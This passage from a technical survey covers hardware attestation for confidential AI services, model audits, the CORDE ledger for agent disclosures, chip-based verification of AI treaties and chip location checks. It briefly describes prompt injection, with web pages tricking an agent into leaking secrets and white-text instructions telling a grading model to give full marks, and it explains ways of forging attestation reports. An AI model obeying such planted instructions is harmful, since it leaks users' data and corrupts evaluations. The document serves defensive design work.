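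The vote provides limited protection. The proposal form has fields for the operator's name and the machine's ID, but none for evidence of where the machine is or who has had access to it. An approved operator can also replace a machine without another vote if the new one uses the same validator key, so someone could win approval for a server in a data centre and later move the node to one in a garage. In effect, members are voting on whether they trust the operator, although attestation was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

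Other networks rely on a cloud provider instead. Marlin, for example, says any operator can join its Oyster network without approval if they use Amazon's Nitro, whose reports Amazon signs. This excludes machines in places like garages but gives Amazon control over who can join. A network can therefore be formally open to everyone and still have all its machines in one company's data centres.

Ritual's employee argues that a network with an invitation list isn't really decentralised, because whoever controls the list controls the network. A commenter on the post objects that existing members could approve newcomers collectively, and that a network with no filter lets one person join under hundreds of identities. The objection is persuasive for networks that compare results, where one extra dishonest member does little harm. It is less persuasive for a network that gives every member the same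 key, because the members would have to judge every newcomer correctly.

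## Confidential AI services and audits of AI workloads

In a private AI service, one company owns the machines, and users want protection from intruders, the company's staff and, if possible, the company itself. In an audit, the machine's owner is trying to convince someone else, such as a regulator, and has a reason to cheat. If countries ever use attested chips to enforce an AI agreement, the owner could be a government with its own laboratories and years to spend on defeating the attestation.

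### How phones check three private AI services

With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the phone checks each server against a public log. The root of trust on these servers is the Secure Enclave, a security processor inside Apple's chips, which holds the keys that decrypt requests. According to Apple, it also picks new random keys for the server's disk at every restart, so nobody can read what an earlier session left there. The servers have no remote shell, and the only logs and metrics that can leave them are those Apple specified in advance.

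Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on sensitive data from phones. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a request first reaches a virtual machine protected by AMD SEV-SNP and then goes to Google's AI chips (TPUs). Google says its "hardened TPU platform" provides protection comparable to a typical TEE.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe how the phone comes to trust the first server:

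1. The phone's software contains a public key for the service. The matching private key stays in Keystore, a Google system that stores keys and uses them on behalf of other programs.
2. The server sends its attestation report to Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network.
3. Borg Prime checks the report and gives the server a signed token.
4. Keystore decrypts the phone's data for the server only if the server has that token.

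This is the passport arrangement from the first section, with Google as both the operator and the verifier.

Meta announced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp in April 2025. It combines AMD confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. The app itself checks the attestation report over attested TLS and compares the measurement with a ledger that an outside company keeps. Sardar and colleagues found the relay flaw in the attested TLS step.

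| | Apple's own servers | Apple on Google Cloud | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the report | The phone | The phone | Borg Prime | The app |
| Root of trust | Secure Enclave | Two independent vendors for sensitive components | AMD and Google's Titan chip | AMD and NVIDIA |
| What outsiders can inspect | Every production release | All binaries, by Apple's promise, and an open-source host stack | Hashes of the server programs | Hashes in the outside ledger |
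| Physical protection | Component imaging, tamper switches and an outside observer | A ledger of all the hardware, plus Google's guards | Google's data-centre security | Data-centre security |

Phones accept a release only after its measurement appears in Apple's log, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software. A malicious release could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it, although its entry would stay in the log.

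### Protection against targeting one user

All three companies route requests through a third party's relay to stop an attacker from steering one person's requests to a compromised server. The relay receives the phone's IP address but can't read the request, and the AI company receives the request without the address.

The service still has to reject people who aren't entitled to use it. Apple uses blind signatures for this. The phone masks a random token before Apple signs it, then removes the mask. The signature remains valid, but Apple can't match the token to the phone that requested it. Google uses a separate server to exchange the device's credentials for an anonymous token.

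Apple also limits which servers can read a request. Its load balancer, which has no access to the user's identity, gives the phone a small set of servers, and the phone encrypts the request only to those. If each request were encrypted to five of 1,000 servers, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt about 0.5% of requests, and couldn't choose which users' requests those were.

Anderson and colleagues found that, under particular conditions, the timing of traffic through the relay in Google's version could reveal which user sent a request. They rated this weakness hard to exploit. Google replied that the number of simultaneous users makes it difficult to match requests to users, though this defence is weaker when fewer people are using the service.

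### What outside reviews found

The NCC Group review took 100 person-days and excluded the AMD platform, the part of the system that attackers have since broken most often. It concluded that Google protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data, for example by having Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server.

Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable, because whoever designs an AI chip could build in a way to leak data. Computing on encrypted data would avoid the problem but is far too slow for modern models. The argument is correct about chips, but it doesn't justify the token system. Adding a secret channel to a chip takes a long time and leaves physical evidence, whereas Google could issue a false token just by deciding to, and the phone couldn't detect it. Google planned to let outside experts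 inspect the attestation evidence, which would narrow this gap.

Apple has similar power in principle, since it makes the phones, the servers and the software on both. But to cheat, it would have to put a bad release in a public log or change the checks on the phones, which researchers can examine.

Publishing the software has already led to one serious finding. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the code that sets up an Apple server when it starts. An attacker who could supply the server's configuration could write files with full privileges and redirect the server's telemetry. The researcher found the flaw in a simulated server, using Apple's public research tools, and received $150,000. Comparing the software with the log couldn't have exposed the flaw, because the flawed code was Apple's own.

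An outside auditor has also examined Apple's controls over how it sets up these servers. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers May 2025 to April 2026. Such audits examine procedures, so they complement code review but can't replace it.

### Changes in 2026

Apple still runs its own servers alongside the new ones at Google. Apple said in June that the Google deployment would gain its full set of protections gradually over the summer. It keeps attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a bug in the code that reads requests doesn't immediately expose them. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Apple and Google developed the open-source host software together so that outsiders could inspect it. In July, Apple added a notice for features that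 use Google's cloud (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*).

Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, presented a four-level scale for confidential AI services in June. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), the lowest level relies on company policy and the highest adds defences against side channels and supply-chain tampering. The scale favours Apple's own system, but Apple's main point, that confidential computing alone isn't enough, is sound.

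InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) argues that the two roots of trust protect users if a single vendor is compromised. That protection depends on which two vendors vouch for a component. Google makes the Titan chip and has physical access to the Intel processors, whose attestation reports researchers have forged with cheap interposers. If a component relied on Intel and Titan alone, Google could in principle defeat both. Apple hasn't said publicly which pairs it uses, and the security guide it promised for later in 2026 would be a good place to do so.

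In September, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026) announced a memory for Private AI Compute that persists between sessions, a move away from storing nothing. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a way to give assistants continuity across a user's devices. Stored memory brings back the rollback problem. If a user deletes a fact and somebody restores an older encrypted copy, the deleted fact may return to the assistant's memory.

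Google has also announced a TPU for confidential AI, the 8tx. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the 8tx's host processors are AMD's fifth-generation EPYC chips. These belong to the Zen 5 family, on which researchers demonstrated the Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior attacks, so customers should insist on the patched firmware.

### What a forged report gains in private inference

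A forger gets the prompts that reach the false server, which might include messages, photos or medical questions. Like someone with a stolen key, the forger also has to get traffic to that server, which is easier for an insider at the data centre than for an outsider.

A forged report would work against Google's service only if Borg Prime accepted it, and against Meta's only if the app accepted it. Google wouldn't need a forgery to read prompts if the whole company decided to do so. To forge a report from Apple's own servers, an attacker would need a key from a Secure Enclave that Apple had certified, and none of the published attacks on Intel and AMD provides one.

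Users probably wouldn't notice a false server. Gu and colleagues point out that it can read a request, pass it to the real service and return the real answer. The public log doesn't reveal the forgery either, and the same is true in Google's federated system.

### Proving that a model passed a test

A developer may want to prove that its model passed a safety test without giving the auditor the weights. The auditor may also want to keep the test questions secret, so that the developer can't train the model on them. A TEE can receive both and reveal only the score:

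1. The auditor and the developer inspect the test program and agree on its measurement.
2. The TEE starts the program and sends each of them a report with a fresh encryption key.
3. The developer encrypts the weights to that key, and the auditor encrypts the questions.
4. The program runs the test and gets a second report that covers the result.

The data field in the second report could be

*d* = H(h_W, h_Q, *r*, *n*)

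Here h_W is the hash of the weights, h_Q the hash of the questions, *r* the score and *n* the auditor's nonce. If the report is genuine, anyone with these four values can confirm that this model got this score on this test.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed this kind of audit in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and built a prototype that ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The design is meant for auditors and developers who don't trust each other.

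In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) adapts the idea to a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to hide the scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the declared model and rules on the whole proposal. The TEE therefore signs a bundle that links the hash of the submitted file, the hash of the cleaned-up text, the model and scoring rules, the time and the result.

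The clean-up removes hidden instructions, such as instructions in white text to give full marks. In Bicakci's design it happens outside the TEE, so a dishonest agency could delete a strong paragraph at this stage and the TEE would correctly score the shortened text. An auditor can detect this by repeating the clean-up on the original file and comparing the hashes, but only if the clean-up always gives the same output for the same file.

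Bicakci stresses that attestation can't show that a score is fair. He also considers zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics instead of trusted hardware to show that someone ran a calculation correctly. They would remove the danger of forged reports, but he judges that they need too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters.

A true report can still mislead if the developer chooses which runs to publish. Suppose a model's answers vary and it passes a test 5% of the time. In 20 attempts, the chance of at least one pass is

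1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The developer could publish that one report and discard the rest. To prevent this, the auditor should issue one nonce for each agreed run and treat a missing result as a failure.

The harder problem is deciding where to run the test. If it runs on the developer's server, the developer could attach an interposer and forge a pass, which might win them a large contract or permission to release a model. The auditor could use the same equipment to steal the weights if the test runs on the auditor's server. A data centre that neither of them controls is safer for both, but both must trust its owner. A forged pass is also more likely to be detected if the auditor can repeat the test on a machine they choose, because the same weights should get a similar score there.

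### Recording what an AI agent discloses

Confidential inference protects a prompt only while it stays inside the TEE. An AI agent that searches the web or books a flight has to send some of the user's information outside it. A web page could also contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into sending a secret to an attacker.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a system that records every such disclosure before it happens. Each record contains the exact data, the recipient and the reason. The agent cannot send anything until a ledger in a separate TEE confirms that it has saved the record.

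The provider could try to hide a disclosure by keeping two ledgers and showing the user the one that omits it. Each ledger therefore has its own key, and the user confirms that the agent writes to the ledger with the key they expect. The ledger also numbers each user's records. When a user asks for their records, the ledger signs the latest number together with the user's nonce. If that number is 14 and record 9 is missing, the user knows that something is wrong.

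Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE with an NVIDIA H100 and a 32-billion-parameter model on 723 tasks that required frequent calls to outside services:

| Measure | Without CORDE | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds |
| Tasks completed correctly | 13.28% | 13.28% |
| Time to record one disclosure | None | 43 milliseconds |

The 0.44% increase is small partly because the model was slow. Each task involved about 18.5 disclosures, which took 0.8 seconds in total to record. If a faster system finished the same task in 15 seconds, recording would add about 5%. Both versions ran in confidential mode, so the figure excludes the overhead of confidential computing itself. The ledger handled about 880 records a second, which the team estimates is enough for 7,300 such tasks at once.

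CORDE gives the user evidence after the agent leaks a secret but doesn't prevent the leak, and the evidence is useful only if somebody reads the records. Shiina and colleagues assume that the TEE hardware works and that a provider avoids misconduct that users could discover. A provider that could forge the ledger's report could run a ledger that omits any records the provider chooses. The user would see a correctly numbered list that looked complete, and would probably learn of the omission only if the recipient or an employee revealed it.

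### Attested chips and international agreements

Governments might one day agree to limit the size of AI training runs or to test every model above a certain size. Each would want to check what the others' data centres computed without letting foreign inspectors copy its own models.

Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips' firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, and the owner would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the declared runs. If a share *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examine *s* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is roughly

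1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

With *f* = 1% and *s* = 300, this is 95%. A few hundred inspections could therefore monitor a very large data centre, as long as the chips' records are true.

Chips are a good target for such checks because large training runs need many thousands of them and few companies can make them. Aarne, Fist and Withers argue in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, that many AI chips already have much of the necessary technology. They warn that this technology would need much stronger security to withstand an owner determined to break it.

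That warning looks even more important after the attacks of 2025 and 2026. An amateur can buy an interposer, and a state can also open the chip package, study the circuits and employ hundreds of people to look for firmware flaws. A forged report could hide a forbidden training run, which might bring billions of dollars or a military advantage. A state could keep its forgery method secret for years.

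Attestation also can't detect undeclared chips. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations. An H100 working at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs about 3 × 10^21 in 90 days, so a hidden data centre with about 32,000 of them could break the limit in that time, even if every declared chip produced a true report. Inspectors therefore need to count the chips that factories make and track them to their owners.

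A rival country may also distrust the manufacturer. If NVIDIA certifies the keys, that country may suspect that the US government could order the company to certify false ones for American data centres. It may also suspect that the chips are used for spying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. NVIDIA denied that they existed, and argued the following month that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. This objection is strong against a remote off switch, since anyone who stole control of it could disable a country's data centres, but weaker against attestation, which only reports on the chip.

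*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. A state that forged its chips' reports would also have to defeat the separate monitoring devices and keep its engineers quiet. The paper acknowledges that much of the technology still has to be built and tested. Until then, a treaty shouldn't depend on chip reports, though they could help inspectors decide where to look.

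### Checking where a chip is

A location check is simpler and closer to practical use. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the rules by sending chips through other countries. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required such verification for controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law.

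Brass and Aarne favour measuring response times in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, because satellite positioning signals are easy to fake. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after *t* milliseconds shows that the chip is within

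distance ≤ 100 km × *t*

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 12 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,200 km away and can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The chip's owner can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than light. An ordinary relay doesn't help the owner, because the nonce still has to reach the real chip and the answer has to come back.

However, the chip must sign quickly. Parno's old security chips took half a second to sign, which would limit the distance only to 50,000 km, a range that covers the whole earth.

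A smuggler can defeat the location check by extracting the chip's key and using it on a small computer in Singapore. Each GPU has its own key, so someone who smuggles 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys, which would be hard unless a firmware flaw made extraction easy. This makes location checks more promising against commercial smugglers than against a state. A forged reply would look normal, and an investigator might discover the fraud only by visiting the address and finding no chip there.

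In 2025, NVIDIA developed its own software for locating its chips. Reuters reported in December that the software uses the GPUs' confidential-computing features and the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers, and that it would be available first for Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install it, so an honest company can use it to track its own chips, but a smuggler can leave it out. It therefore can't enforce export rules unless the seller or the government makes regular responses from the software a condition of the sale.

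## Proving where a machine is and who controls it

A customer worried about interposers needs to know whose building the server is in and who can open its case. An ordinary attestation report contains neither fact, and response times can only locate the chip to within hundreds of kilometres.

Google lets anyone download the virtual firmware that its confidential virtual machines start with. According to the Ritual employee's post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, someone could boot that firmware on a TDX server in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

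A custody endorsement is a signed statement of who physically controls a machine. The verifier checks it alongside the attestation report and rejects any machine that no trusted organisation has endorsed. An attacker who steals a key from an unendorsed server gains little, because the key's certificate still identifies that server's processor. The attacker would need physical access to an endorsed machine.

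The general term for such evidence is "proof of cloud", which Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* defines as cryptographic proof that a workload runs on hardware in a known environment. (Flashbots is a company whose services include BuilderNet.) One registry also uses the term as its name.

### AMD's key for cloud providers

AMD's version needs no separate document, because the signing key itself identifies the cloud provider. An SEV-SNP chip normally signs reports with its VCEK. The alternative, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), comes from a seed that AMD keeps for each registered provider. Sakurai describes the process:

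1. The provider asks AMD for a VLEK for one machine, giving its chip ID and firmware versions.
2. AMD derives the key from that provider's seed and certifies it.
3. The provider installs the key, and the chip's firmware signs reports with it instead of the VCEK.
4. The customer checks the certificate, which connects the report to the provider.

AMD intends the VLEK for cloud providers, so a hospital with its own servers probably can't get one. It also works only on SEV-SNP.

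### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements

With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), the owner of a server signs the statement, or somebody else signs it on the owner's behalf. The scheme uses two identifiers. Each processor has a permanent registration ID. The server as a whole has a Platform Instance Identity (PIID), which it generates when it first starts and replaces after a factory reset. Flashbots explains how a cloud provider would use them:

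1. The provider records the registration IDs of the processors it buys.
2. When a new server generates its PIID, an Intel-signed manifest connects the PIID to the processors inside.
3. The provider checks those processors against its inventory and signs an endorsement of the PIID.
4. The customer's verifier compares the PIID in the endorsement with the one that accompanies the attestation report.

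*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies the format for Intel platforms. An endorsement contains one PIID, one owner's name and a period of validity. Anyone can sign a false statement that a server belongs to Google, so the customer has to decide in advance whose signatures to accept. The verifier has to report the owner's name without judging whether that owner is acceptable, so a customer who sees "endorsement valid" and doesn't read the name could accept a machine that belongs to anybody.

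The format has no way to cancel a single endorsement. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, though Bronk and colleagues recommend short periods. If a provider endorses a server in June 2026 and thieves take it a year later, the server can pass the check until June 2031 unless someone resets it or revokes a certificate. A 30-day endorsement would expire within 30 days of the theft. The provider can revoke the certificate used to sign the endorsement, but this cancels every other endorsement signed under it. Using separate certificates for small batches of servers would limit the disruption.

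A factory reset gives the server a new PIID, so the old endorsement no longer matches it. This works well when a provider sells a machine, but less well after a key theft. A thief who copied the old signing key can keep presenting it with the old endorsement until somebody revokes the key's certificate or the endorsement expires.

The PIID doesn't change after an ordinary security update, so the provider doesn't have to endorse its whole fleet again. But because it stays the same, outsiders can also use it to recognise the same machine in different places, and the endorsement reveals the owner's name.

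Intel has released open-source tools for making and checking endorsements, although the format is still a draft. Google has introduced a simpler check for TDX. According to Flashbots, a customer looks up the Platform Provisioning ID, another identifier in the report's certificates, in Google's public "confidential host registry". The basement server would fail this check. The customer still has to look up the ID, because the report itself looks the same as before.

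### Data Center Execution Assurance

An endorsed server can still run a modified hypervisor. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines the confidential virtual machine's report with one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified.

A "mix-and-match" attack can deceive a customer who asks for both reports. The operator runs the virtual machine on a server in a garage and forwards the TPM's challenge to a server in the cloud. The customer receives a genuine Intel report from the garage and a genuine TPM report from the cloud, both with the right nonce. Comparing the measurements may not reveal the attack, because two computers with identical software have identical measurements.

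On a rented physical server, DCEA connects the reports in four steps:

1. At startup, an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor and the software that provides a virtual TPM. It records the results in two registers of the server's physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers contain approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half of this key, and the cloud provider's certificate identifies the physical TPM.
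3. The confidential virtual machine puts the same hash into its own report.
4. The verifier checks both nonces, both signatures, the hash and the provider's certificate, then compares the measurements that the two reports have in common.

Suppose the garage server's virtual TPM has a key with the hash 33D1, and the cloud server's key has the hash 8E07. The Intel report from the garage contains 33D1, so it doesn't match the TPM report from the cloud. The attacker can't install a hypervisor on the cloud server that would help with the attack, because the TPM registers would change and the key would stop working.

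In an ordinary managed cloud, the provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the connection weaker, because it depends on the provider's conduct rather than on a key sealed by hardware.

Rezabek and colleagues also prove mathematically that DCEA prevents these attacks, but the proof assumes that nobody can forge a hardware signature. TEE.fail broke that assumption for Intel. A thief with a stolen Intel key could write 8E07 into a forged report and pair it with a genuine TPM report from a rented cloud server. To catch this, the verifier would also have to check that the processor named in the Intel report belongs to the provider. It therefore makes sense to combine DCEA with POE, which Rezabek and colleagues describe as complementary, or with a list like Google's.

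DCEA needs more cooperation from the cloud provider than an endorsement does, because the provider has to certify its TPMs and give customers access to them. Of the five providers that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google fully supported TDX with the necessary TPMs in both managed and physical-server form. AMD's chips lack the runtime registers that the comparison uses. The TPM's certificate can also reveal which region and zone a customer uses. The virtual machine can hide this by doing the comparison itself and releasing only the result.

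### The Proof of Cloud registry

Some hosting companies won't sign anything about their servers. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose founders include Phala, Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion, sends its own members to check. It is building an append-only public registry that links chip IDs to the buildings that house the machines. Several members must verify each entry, and a majority must vote to add it.

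The alliance has defined three levels of assurance:

| Level | Evidence | Status in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People confirm that a machine is under a particular provider's control | In use |
| 2 | DCEA's connection between the virtual machine and a TPM | Not deployed |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring | Not deployed |

zkVerify (2025), a member that checks cryptographic proofs for blockchains, describes the first ceremony. Members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. They used scripts prepared in advance, sent the machines random challenges, checked the TDX reports as they arrived and compared hashes of the results. This makes it harder for one dishonest member to invent a machine.

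Inspecting every processor in person would be very slow for a large network, and a visit shows only where a machine was that day. If somebody moves a server the next morning, its chip ID stays the same. Inspections alone therefore can't support Phala's advertised claim that its customers can "detect and revoke compromised or relocated hardware immediately". Immediate detection would need something like the third level.

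Ritual's employee also found that the registry had no public search interface and that smart contracts could not consult it. A network could use the alliance's results, as Secret Network did for a time, but it had to rely on the alliance to report them correctly.

### TEE Anchor

TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own design, lets any organisation endorse machines without a committee or a TPM. A bank, for example, could do it like this:

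1. The bank's administrator gets the chip ID from a signed attestation report or from the chip maker's certificate, after checking the signature.
2. The bank issues its own certificate for that chip ID and publishes it.
3. A customer verifies the machine's attestation report in the usual way.
4. The customer then checks the bank's certificate and compares its chip ID with the one in the verified evidence.

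An attacker can download the bank's certificate and send it with a report from their own server. But if the bank endorsed chip B4E9 and the report comes from chip 61C2, the customer will reject the report, even if the attacker has stolen 61C2's signing key.

Sakurai could have endorsed the attestation key instead of the chip ID, but that key changes with every update to the trusted computing base, so the bank would have had to issue new certificates each time. The bank can revoke a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects a break-in, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

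The extra check added 5.2 milliseconds, or 36%, to the time needed to verify a TDX report. It added 5.5 milliseconds when Microsoft's remote service verified an SGX report, but this was only a 4.5% increase because contacting Microsoft took up most of the verification time. Sakurai also tested the design with Arm's CCA, but only in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

### How the schemes compare

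| | VLEK | POE | DCEA | Proof of Cloud registry | TEE Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | AMD | The owner or its representative | The cloud provider certifies the TPM | Several alliance members | Any organisation |
| Identifier | A key specific to the provider | PIID | The TPM's key | Chip ID | Chip ID |
| Chips | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX | Intel TDX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA |
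| Added trust | The provider | The signer and the owner | The provider and its TPMs | The alliance and the hosting company | The organisation |
| Revocation | Through AMD | Expiry, factory reset or revoking the signing certificate | Withdrawing the TPM's certificate | Shared revocation list | The organisation's own list |
| Status | For registered cloud providers | Draft format, open-source tools | Prototype on Google Cloud | Human inspections | Open-source prototype |
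| Measured delay | No figure | No figure | 300 ms for a virtual TPM's report, 550 ms for a hardware TPM's | No figure | About 5 ms |

The delays come from different work. A TPM has to sign a new statement about the host's software, whereas a TEE Anchor verifier reads a certificate prepared earlier. DCEA takes about 0.6 seconds in total, which is tolerable once per connection, and it gives the customer evidence about the hypervisor.

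None of these schemes identifies the GPU, but they still help against the TEE.fail attack that used a borrowed NVIDIA report, because that attack also needed a forged CPU report.

### Insiders, suppliers and governments

An endorsement is only as reliable as the signer's knowledge of what has happened to the machine. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) gives the example of a data-centre operator who secretly moves an endorsed server to an uncontrolled building. The server keeps its PIID and continues to pass until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its inventory. A dishonest operator may not even need to move the server, since someone on the staff could install an interposer where it stands.

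Tampering can also happen before the endorsement. One company may make the hardware, another may assemble the server and a third may manage its software, so people at several companies could have had access to it. Sakurai leaves these risks to the organisation and suggests a factory reset when an Intel machine arrives. No reset can help if somebody extracted an AMD Milan chip's root seed before delivery, and the new owner would endorse its chip ID in good faith.

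A government can pressure even an honest operator. Ritual's employee points to US national security letters, which demand records and can forbid the recipient from telling the customer. By his count, the US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. A cloud provider controls the network and firmware around a TEE, and he fears that a government could compel it to collect data there. Whether a demand for records could force a company to attach an interposer is less clear. The endorsement would remain accurate even if the operator complied, because the machine would still be in the right building. It mainly helps here by identifying the operator, so customers can at least choose which country's laws apply.

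### An attacker in the right data centre

An attacker with a credit card can rent a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud provider, as anyone can, and start the approved program on it. The machine's report is genuine, and its chip ID is on the provider's list. If the client's protocol checks only a nonce, the attacker can relay this report to the client while the client's connection ends at the attacker's laptop. The custody check passes because the report came from the right data centre.

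The client therefore still needs to bind the report to the connection. Sakurai assumes some binding, such as a report that covers the server's certificate, when arguing that TEE Anchor is a defence against relay.

An attacker who rents a whole physical server can often install the hypervisor, and so legitimately gets the control that several of the software attacks on AMD's chips need. A report forged by one of those attacks would contain an endorsed chip ID. Firmware updates can stop the known attacks, so the verifier has to require recent versions as well as a trusted location. It would also help if endorsements distinguished servers that the provider manages from those it hands over to tenants.

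### Trusting the operator again

Confidential computing was supposed to remove the cloud provider from the parties that customers have to trust. A reader of the Ritual employee's post asked whether its advice amounted to "we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS". The employee replied that the problem is attackers with physical access, and that large providers' data centres are a practical way to keep them out. Flashbots adds that cloud TEEs already depended on the operator not to attack the hardware. An endorsement makes this trust explicit and lets customers check whom they are trusting.

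Both answers are reasonable, but the reader is right that a provider's signature doesn't protect a customer from that provider. The TEE still offers more than the provider's promise alone, because an employee can't read the memory just by logging in; someone would have to attack the TEE.

Defenders of custody checks argue that a physical attack is hard to carry out unnoticed at a guarded site. The attacker has to get equipment past security, attach it to a live server and retrieve the data. Several people may learn of the plan, and any of them could report it. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, sees the technology's real value as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". She argues that a single whistleblower could destroy a cloud provider's business. Secret Labs, which runs its own confidential virtual machines in certified data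 centres, calls a physical attack "effectively impossible" there.

"Impossible" is too strong, since technicians have a reason to open servers and can install an interposer in minutes. Still, the argument about cost is persuasive for a large provider, which would risk its whole business for one customer's data. It is weaker for a small hosting company with few staff and little reputation to lose, and weakest in a shared building where customers install their own servers, because even if the building is well guarded, the server's owner has a key to the rack. The verifier therefore needs to know both where the machine is and who can open it.

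### Tamper-resistant and open hardware

A chip that protected its secrets from its owner would make most of these endorsements unnecessary. The Trustless TEE Initiative supports research on such chips. One project, involving the Belgian university UCLouvain and the organisation SIMPLE-Crypto, uses a physical unclonable function (PUF) to create the signing key.

Chips made from the same design differ slightly because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. A physical unclonable function (PUF) uses those differences to regenerate the same secret key whenever the chip needs it, so the chip never has to store the key permanently. An attacker who opens the chip to probe its circuits tends to destroy the differences that produce the key. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach also see PUFs as a way to depend less on chip makers.

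A PUF wouldn't be enough by itself. If software used the regenerated key in ordinary memory, an interposer could still reveal it, as happened with Intel's signing enclave. The chip has to sign internally. It also needs protected measurements and fresh memory, because the DDRop attack got a false statement signed with a genuine key without extracting the key.

Customers also need to check that the factory built the chip they expected. Another part of the initiative combines openly published chip designs with IRIS, a method for inspecting finished chips without destroying them. Outsiders could look for backdoors in an open design and then compare the finished chip with it. A third project, led by the company Fabric Cryptography, aims to develop a complete new TEE.

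Ritual's employee says these research programmes will take years and cost millions of dollars. The PUF signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the complete TEE needs a feasibility study before anyone can start building it.
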